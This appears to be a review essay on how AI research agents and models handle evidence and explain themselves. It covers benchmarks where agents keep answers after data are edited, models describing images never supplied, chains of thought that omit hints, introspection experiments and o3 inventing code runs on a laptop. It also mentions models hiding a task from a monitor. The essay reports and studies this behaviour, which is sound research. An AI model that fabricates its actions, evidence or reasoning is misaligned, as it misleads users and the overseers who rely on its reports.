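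*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in everyday stories with a gap to explain. Eight models averaged 84.5% when choosing an explanation and 38.2% when writing one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because models can get half the two-option questions right by guessing, and a sensible written explanation can be marked wrong for differing from the reference. These results give Schupbach's reply some support, since models do much better when someone else supplies the candidates.

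But a good list would not solve everything. *AbductionBench* also includes a task in which the model names the hacking group behind an attack, answering after each of four to six turns as it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence. In 78.5% of 400 trials, the model named the same group every time, yet the final answers were right only about 20% of the time. Only seven trials went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Willingness to change isn't enough either, since the smallest model changed its answer in 48% of trials and never found the right group. The researchers turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to a minimum, and most of the eight models were small or mid-sized, so stronger models that reason at length may do better.

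In *AbductionBench*'s other tasks, reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions from their first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis. Claiming that cache misses fell when the miss rate stayed flat is a contradiction of this kind, and a checker could look for it without knowing the true cause.

### Epistemic luck

Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief, and may have good reason to trust the clock, but doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. Chacón Sartori, drawing on Duncan Pritchard's work, argues that the model's success with jacobi-2d was lucky in a similar way, because the action worked but not for the reason the model gave. He also uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between a performance that is merely accurate, like a lucky shot that hits the target, and one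 that succeeds through skill.

The comparison with a stopped clock may not fully hold. The model's changes helped in 72% of rounds, and if that is well above chance, something reliable produced them, probably the advice in its training data. Choosing vectorisation because it usually helps is not luck, even for someone who can't say why it helps. It would be luck if the model had chosen vectorisation *because* it expected fewer cache misses, since the speed-up would have had nothing to do with that reason.

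Chacón Sartori's three-part standard for justification requires actions to be properly based on explanations, and he concludes that the models' actions were not. But his averages can't establish that conclusion, because they don't show whether actions succeeded more often in the rounds where the explanation matched. Even if they did, that wouldn't be enough, since an action can succeed in the same round as a correct explanation without depending on it.

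Resampling would be a more direct test. A researcher could change the miss rate from 22% to almost zero and run the model again from that point. If the model still recommended vectorisation just as often, cache misses were probably not its reason, despite what it wrote. If it switched to something else, the explanation did guide the action, and the mistake would matter more, because the model would pass over vectorisation in programs that have few cache misses but would run faster with it.

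## Research agents that keep their answers when the data change

An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 received a data file from a study of human hamstring tendons and a multiple-choice question about which of four genes researchers had used to identify the tendon's endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The expected answer was PECAM1, but someone had deleted that gene from the file. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset's gene list but answered PECAM1 anyway, because it was "the only option left". The benchmark (a standard set of test questions with an answer key) marked the answer fully correct.

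To find out how often a research agent's correct answers depend on the data supplied with the question, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited the data and ran the same agents again. They use the term "noticing without acting" for cases where the agent's observations reflect the change but its answer does not. Similarly, Mythos 5 could recognise a real target when asked and still attack it.

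### Three edits to the same data

Most of the questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. The part of BAISBench used in the paper has 193 questions, but only 22 could be settled by calculating one statistic from the supplied files. The data didn't support the benchmark's own answer to four of those, which left 18.

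Zhang and Li chose the statistic for each question in advance. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the data support whichever gene has the largest difference. They then made three edited versions of each dataset.

| Evidence | Edit to the tendon data | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes; rename cells and donors | PECAM1 |
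| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

Zhang and Li checked each edit by recalculating the statistic on the new files and on the raw counts stored in them. They also removed clues that could reveal the edits. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name left in the header of a compressed file, and some files included summaries of the original data. Zhang and Li removed the summaries and rewrote every file in the same way, including the unedited ones. Each run started afresh without web access, and the agent recorded its answer, its confidence and whether the data supported the answer.

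Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs that meet all of these conditions:

- The agent answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is withdrawn, it changes its answer or reports that the data can't settle the question.
- When the evidence is reversed, it switches to the answer that the data now support.

An agent can meet the second condition without changing its answer. In three runs on the tendon question, Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose PECAM1 after the deletion but passed because it reported that the data couldn't determine the answer. The preserved version is a check on chance variation and doesn't count toward the score. The Claude agents gave the same answer on it as on the original data 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run.

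### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish grounding from a single run. They show that, for any transcript and answer an agent produces on a dataset, two agents could produce exactly that transcript and answer but respond differently to some edit of the data.

The proof constructs two agents that run the same code, see the same output and answer PECAM1 on the original tendon file. When the file is reversed, the first agent switches to PAX7, while the second still answers PECAM1. A grader who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, although only the first agent's answer is grounded.

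The proposition needs a small qualification, because its proof works only if the agent read something that the edit would have changed. An agent that never opens the file can't respond to an edit of it, so the transcript of a single run is enough to show that its answer didn't come from the data. A single run still can't confirm that an answer is grounded in the data.

Transcripts can still be useful evidence despite the proof. Zhang and Li gave a second copy of Opus 5.5 condensed transcripts and the original answer key, and had it judge the runs. On reversed data, it scored a run that followed the data above one that didn't only 12% of the time. This rose to 83% after they told the judge that matching the key was not sufficient, so the transcripts contained useful signs that the judge had not used. But these runs used edited data, which contradicted the agent's expectations. When the data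 match those expectations, as the original data do, the transcript may contain nothing that distinguishes a careful analysis from a recited fact.

### How much of the accuracy depended on the data

Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy when given the data, and still scored 83% when given only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
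|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs they reported that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those they still gave the expected answer. The 35% figure understates their candor because it excludes reports that the data gave "partial" support, as Opus 5.5 reported for the tendon file. The agents claimed full support in only 16% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, and their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100.

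Reversed evidence is a harder test because the data do support an answer. The Claude agents switched to that answer in 61% of runs and kept their old one in 30%.

Haiku's lead in the last column deserves caution, because part of it came from cases where Haiku changed its answer after a deletion without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires such a report, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%. With 18 questions, the differences between individual models are also uncertain.

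### Derived, eliminated and recalled answers

The edits distinguish several ways of reaching a correct answer. Zhang and Li call an answer derived if the agent reacts when the evidence is deleted and follows the evidence when it is reversed. An agent that keeps its answer after the deletion but follows the reversal probably worked by elimination, because deleting PECAM1 leaves the evidence against the other three genes intact. An agent that keeps its answer through both edits probably recalled it from training. Of the 16 runs on the tendon question, three fit the derived pattern, two the elimination pattern and eleven the recall pattern. Across all 18 questions, fewer than half of the correct runs were derived, and roughly a fifth fell into each of the other two groups. Zhang and Li note that these patterns describe the agents' behaviour and are not observations of how they reasoned.

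The measure undervalues elimination. An agent that rules out three genes after checking them and picks the fourth has used the data, but it has also assumed that one of the four must be right. A multiple-choice format encourages that assumption. This is another form of van Fraassen's bad lot problem, and here a version of "none of the above" helps. When Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was withdrawn. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less when the evidence was reversed and the right response was to change the answer.

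To test whether the agents were recalling answers instead of analyzing the data, Zhang and Li took ten questions about named genes and replaced every gene name, in both the data and the question, with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy on these questions rose from 39% to 69%.

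This is strong evidence that familiar gene names kept the agents from following the data. A comparison from the main experiment fits this explanation less well. Agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If prior knowledge were the only obstacle, the first figure should have been lower. But a wrong answer can also come from a strong prior belief, so this comparison is a weaker test than hiding the names.

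Agents can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. Zhang and Li edited four synthetic genetics problems, where the models had little to recall. In one, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. When they swapped the groups, its estimate changed to −1.87, as it should have. It scored zero on the benchmark both times because its estimates were too far from the true values.

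### When prior knowledge is a good reason

Someone who knows that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells has an excellent reason to answer PECAM1, even if the gene has been deleted from the data file. The question is which gene researchers *used*, and the deletion doesn't change that. So the agent gave a true answer and had good grounds for it. But those grounds weren't in the file, so its score is no evidence that it can analyse data, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

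Evidence-grounded accuracy can penalise prior knowledge, although Zhang and Li write that it doesn't because it requires only that the answer stay responsive to the data. An agent with strong enough prior knowledge should reject some reversed datasets, because the data are more likely to be wrong than what it already knows, as Hume argued about reports of miracles. The measure will count this as a failure.

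Zhang and Li's best example is a question about RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. In the reversed file, RHO was about 70 times as active in cone cells as in rods. Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, from known biology. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 has a column with this kind of error, and that there is one chance in a million that biologists are wrong about rods. Both would explain the reading equally well, so an error in the column is still 1,000 times more probable. Sonnet 5 was also right that the column was wrong, because Zhang and Li had altered it.

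They object that the agent distrusted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. Some selectivity is reasonable, since a surprising reading is more likely to be an error than an expected one. But an agent that checks only surprising results will miss every error that supports the answer it expects.

Most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so their choice is harder to defend than Sonnet 5's. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Those proportions vary from sample to sample, so general knowledge gives little reason to reject the data in the file. The experiment with hidden names can't be used to distinguish reasonable distrust from stubbornness, because hiding the names removes the grounds for both.

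How much an agent can rely on what it already knows also depends on its task. Memory may be the better source for looking up a settled fact. In research, an agent can't treat memory as the final authority, because a real discovery that overturned a textbook would at first look just like one of the reversed files. An agent could serve both purposes by reporting that the data point to PAX7, that this contradicts known biology, and that someone should check the file. A multiple-choice test doesn't allow that answer.

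### What agents write while they work

Editing the data shows what an agent's answer responds to, but little about how the agent handles evidence while it works. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this from transcripts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or working out the wiring of a hidden network of resistors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models.

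Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a sample of 626 transcripts in two passes. In the first, it marked the steps in each message, for instance as a hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment, and supported each label with a quotation. In the second, it drew links between the steps, such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this evidence contradicts that one". The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as evidence that led to no later judgment or hypothesis, which they counted as not taken up.

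In 68% of transcripts the agent failed to use some evidence, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis. The agent revised a hypothesis after seeing evidence against it in only 26% of transcripts. In 53% it made at least one claim it never tested.

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum to check. The simulation had six hydrogen atoms in a signal where the real spectrum had three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors. The mismatch was a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the answer was false. Simulations do contain errors, but the agent had no particular reason to suspect one of this kind.

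The 68% is the share of transcripts with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent collects 20 results and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused, 64% of its transcripts will contain at least one. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used tools the most, had a rate of 81%, against 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent that never revises a hypothesis may have been right the first time, or may have been following a set procedure with nothing to revise. The 26% has the same weakness, because an agent that never meets a refutation cannot revise a belief in response to one.

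The labeller was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. This pushes up the figure for unused evidence, because evidence counts as unused when it has no link. The labeller also read 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed cases where an agent came back to a result much later.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 transcripts and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but this is close to what chance would produce. Each of them accepted nearly every label, and people who do that will agree about 92% of the time even if they pick the few errors at random. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.067, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts rarely rejected the same labels. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure, which gives 0.853 because it doesn't count the experts' shared tendency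 to accept labels as a source of chance agreement. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, an appendix gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of revision after refutation as 4%, but a table in the same appendix gives 41%.

This kind of labelling can show what agents put into words, at a scale no human team could manage, but not what their answers depended on. The diagram would miss a link if an agent used a result without mentioning it, and would show a false one if an agent cited a result that made no difference to its answer. The individual cases, with their quotations, are more convincing than the totals.

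### Making agents keep a record

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that improving the scaffold, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, would not solve the problem. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, neither of which required an agent to track its beliefs.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold in which an agent records each hypothesis in a permanent log, with a probability that it is true and a reason for that number. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it has certified as trustworthy. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it must shelve it and explain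 why.

They tried this with a GPT-5.5 agent that had to find out which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and what rule explains the pattern. In one run, the agent gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 as evidence came in. It refined the idea and gave the new version 0.58, which it later lowered to 0.18. Readers can see from the log when and why the agent gave up each version, which is very hard to reconstruct from an ordinary transcript.

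Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran a comparison agent with the same model and research tools, which planned its work but kept no such log. Over three runs, 83% of its classified steps were tests and none were belief updates, whereas the agent with the protocol went through the whole cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and belief. This difference is less informative than it seems, because the protocol includes a tool for updating beliefs and the comparison agent had none.

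Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the two agents' behavior but not the accuracy of their conclusions, so it is unknown whether the protocol improved the results. The agent with the protocol tested its final rules by predicting structures for compounds it hadn't yet examined, but there is no matching figure for the other agent.

The log also records only what the agent reports about itself. The agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so an agent inclined to explain away contrary evidence could do so and still produce an orderly log. The results contain a hint of this, since every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. If ten hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough. Hypotheses formed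 by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for support.

Weaker models benefited less from the protocol. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never linked the results to any of the hypotheses. A log at least makes that failure easy to spot. It would also make Zhang and Li's test more informative, because a researcher could reverse the data and check whether the recorded probability changed, even if the final answer didn't.

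### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The gene agents had real data and often reported it accurately, including which parts were missing. Other models describe data they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area on a nonexistent brain scan and diagnosed a stroke. When asked for the number on a licence plate, it replied that the plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342.

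Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage effect" for cases in which a model describes an image it never received, without showing uncertainty or indicating that it is imagining the image. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real image or task. The mirage effect is a very pure form of confabulation, whereas the agent that called PECAM1 "the only option left" was honest about the evidence but gave an answer that the evidence didn't determine.

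The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. Models described nonexistent images less often in ordinary chat interfaces than when accessed directly through software.

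In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and skin cancers were among the most common diagnoses. The model was falsely told that an image was attached, which makes its assumption that there was one more understandable. But it still had no basis for a diagnosis, just as someone who can't find an X-ray they believe a colleague sent has no basis for describing the lungs.

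Mirages also inflate test scores. On six image benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, partly through lucky guesses. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 44% without, or 67% of its original score. Random guessing would score 20%, so GPT-5.1 was 45.5 points above chance with images and about 24 points above chance without them. It therefore kept just over half of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which suggests that many answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions.

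GPT-5.1 scored higher when it answered as if it could see a missing image than when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if it can see uses cues that it doesn't use when guessing openly. But they didn't examine the model's internal activity, and the instruction to guess may have made it more cautious.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a wrong image or a blank one. When the image was wrong or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 still answered about 76% of the questions and GPT-5.4 about 97%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty and could have counted a confident, accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. When the models first had to classify the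 image as related, unrelated or blank, the rates fell to about 15% and 24%. The models could usually tell that the image was useless but rarely checked unless asked, whereas the gene agents often did check and still gave the same answers.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. They prove that, on questions about images, the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

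I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, so this is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 99% of the time, using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training on such questions therefore does little to make a model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering without the right image.

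An answer based on a real image can look just like a mirage, so a single run may not be enough to tell them apart. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference inside two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. Simple classifiers then identified mirage-like answers from the models' internal activity with 61% accuracy in one model and 72% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Internal activity therefore contains some information that a transcript lacks, but the researchers still needed pairs of runs to label the answers the classifiers learned from. Those labels are also rough, because a model may use an image and still reach the answer it would have given without it.

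Ahmed and colleagues tried to train models out of this habit. They showed models each question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained them to decline unless the image was the proper one. Across ten open models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same type as the proper one, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also began to decline some questions shown with the proper image. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point.

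## Models explaining their own reasoning and actions

People and language models readily explain why they did something, and their explanations can be sensible but wrong. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s, usually by designing experiments in which they know what influenced a choice but the person who made it doesn't. Researchers can run similar experiments on a model, and they can also read and alter its activations.

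### People who give reasons they didn't have

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choice by qualities such as the fabric, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation infer a likely cause from the circumstances and their general beliefs about choices, much as a bystander would, rather than observing the cause directly.

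Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, mention a 1978 objection to this: the position effect is a fact about the whole group, so it can't establish what any particular shopper had access to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have also mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that one pair felt softer without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

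Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid the first objection, because the experimenters record what each person chose. In the original 2005 experiment, participants looked at photographs of two faces, picked the one they found more attractive, and were then handed the photograph and asked to explain their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, and 70% of the swaps remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features can't have been the reason for their original choice.

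Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices and found few systematic differences, so a reader of the transcripts would have had trouble identifying the confabulations. The participants may have partly detected the swaps, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs of covert detection in people's behaviour and pupil size. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study in which people based their reports on both their own decision and the false feedback, and relied more on the feedback when the internal evidence was weak.

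The most famous case comes from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw only to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene only to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and he explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

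Philosopher William Hirstein argued in *Brain Fiction* (2005) that confabulation requires two failures. One part of the brain produces a bad claim, and another fails to check it before the person asserts it. Healthy people also produce many bad claims, but they reject most of them. On this account, confabulators differ from healthy people because they lack this check, and a fluent explanation is no sign that the check took place.

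### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now very old, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When asked how it got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

To find out what the model had done, the researchers built a more readable substitute for it from "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features contributed to the answer. They found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9 of the two numbers being added. Together these give 95, and the researchers found no carrying step.

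The researchers tested part of this by intervening on the feature for "6 plus 9". That feature also became active in a very different text, a journal citation where the model had to supply the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without any such guide. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a step that resembles carrying. The model's explanation was also partly right, since the final 5 did come from adding the 6 and the 9.

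### What makes a reason the real one

The carrying method correctly gives 95. A teacher could check the whole explanation, find no errors, and still be misinformed about how the model got the answer. The patient's remark about the chicken shed was likewise a good reason to pick a shovel. In both cases, the stated reason supports the conclusion but wasn't what led to it.

On a causal account of basing, Claude based its answer on the estimate and the last digit, because they produced it. Such accounts have a familiar problem with roundabout causes. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees a woman he knows, gets rattled, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for it. Defenders of causal accounts reply that the reason must cause the belief in the right way, but they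 have had great difficulty saying what that way is.

The test in doxastic accounts is instead whether the believer thinks the reason is a good one. Keith Lehrer supported this kind of view in 1971 with the case of a lawyer who becomes convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent. The lawyer then works out a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He stays convinced only because of his faith in the cards, without which he would give way to the general feeling against his client. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows that the client is innocent, because he sees that the argument proves it. Many philosophers don't share this intuition.

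I think the causal account is more useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it helps predict what the model will do. The lawyer, for example, would have thought his client guilty if the cards had pointed the other way, whatever the evidence. On a purely doxastic account, Claude's answer would be based on carrying as long as Claude endorsed that explanation, and the shoppers' choice would likewise be based on the fabric. A model's sincere account of its reasons could then hardly ever be wrong.

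The doxastic account is right that reasons can change. A belief first based on the cards may later be based on the argument. Some choice-blindness studies report that people's preferences shift towards the face they were wrongly told they had chosen, so an invented reason may become a real one. This can happen quickly in a language model, because its explanation becomes part of the text it continues from. If Claude then added another pair of numbers in writing, it might well carry the 1 because it had just said that it does.

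Marshall Swain proposed a compromise in which a reason can count as a basis for a belief if it would have sustained the belief without the actual cause. A researcher could apply this test to Claude by disabling the two routes it uses to add and checking whether it could still add by carrying.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

A model that answers an arithmetic problem in one word writes out no reasoning, but even a written chain of thought can omit what determined the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave plausible reasoning for answers they had taken from superficial cues in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models could often still reach the right answer.

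In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or hidden data containing the answer. When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date.

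Removing the hint directly tests whether an answer was causally based on it, but the test needs a control because models sometimes change their answers on a rerun. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model switches to a given option in 40% of runs with a hint and in 4% of reruns without one. Then about one in ten of the switches made with the hint would have happened without it, and in those cases the model had no influence to report. That is far too few to explain why models don't mention the hint in three-quarters of cases.

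A model that leaves out a hint may have several reasons and list only some of them, as people do, which is different from stating a false reason. The failure is clearer when the written steps themselves depend on the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the tracing found no sign of a real calculation. When the user also suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The next step was to multiply by 5, so it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians it is about 0.755). Changing the suggested answer changed the steps to match. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever answer the user had suggested.

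Models' explanations can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to think at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

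### When the model needs the text

Several researchers reply that these experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, and leaving out a step would usually make the answer wrong.

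METR tested this in 2025 by making the hints hard to use, so that a model had to work something out to get the answer from them. The chains of thought then almost always showed that the model was using the hint. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar distinction between reasoning text that rationalises an answer and text that computes it. They found that when a model needed written reasoning to do a task, it had great difficulty hiding the task from a monitor unless it received substantial help.

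The earlier results fit this fairly well. When Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and its answer stayed the same, the model presumably didn't need the rest. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of open models, cites earlier work that found faithfulness to depend on the combination of model, task and reasoning. It also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though with only one kind of hint and one benchmark.

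This reply is good, but it covers only the content that the task requires. A model that works through a hard hint has to write down its working, but not why it chose to trust the hint or that it would have preferred another answer. In the cosine example, dividing 4 by 5 was a real part of how the model got 0.8, but the model presented the result as a cosine. Readers can therefore learn a lot from a chain of thought about how a model solved a difficult problem, but should expect to learn less about its motives.

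### A word put in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that resembles tests of choice blindness. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident.

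Next, Lindsey altered the model's activations. He obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations when someone asked about bread and subtracting the average for other words. He added this pattern while the model was reading the original sentence, before the reply. The model then tended to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for another word didn't have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply.

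The model's claim of ownership therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state. It wasn't just guessing from the transcript, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers supposedly did, because the transcript was the same in both cases. But its explanation of why the word came to mind was false, since Lindsey had put it there. In the "bread" example the model noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it, but in another example the explanation was more plausible and the model asserted it confidently. If the model was doing anything like Hirstein's check, it seems to have tested only whether the explanation sounded right.

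A random word in reply to an unrelated sentence is much more conspicuous than one face swapped for another, and asking whether the word was an accident tends to encourage the model to say yes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.1 is better than people at spotting a swap.

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could give the concept away. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the thought. Details in the model's reports, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be embellishment, because the experiment could not confirm them.

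Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate and depends on that state. The dependence must also be internal, so a report does not count if the model learned about itself by rereading its own output. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells models that half of the trials contain an injection, and scores noticing an injection separately from naming it. Separate scores are useful because a model could detect that something is wrong and then make up what it is.

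### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Asked for a random prime number, it described tests it had not performed, and it made excuses when the number turned out not to be prime. When a user asked where it had timed a program, o3 said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers over. Transluce automatically sampled many more conversations and found similar fabrications in o1 and o3-mini.

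Transluce offered one explanation that would make this confabulation in the strict sense. OpenAI's software discarded the model's chain of thought after each turn, so when a user asked o3 how it had got its last answer, that reasoning was no longer in its input. The model was then in much the same position as the hemisphere that had to explain the shovel, and it could have told the user that the reasoning was missing. Training that rewards right answers may also have taught it to guess confidently rather than admit ignorance.

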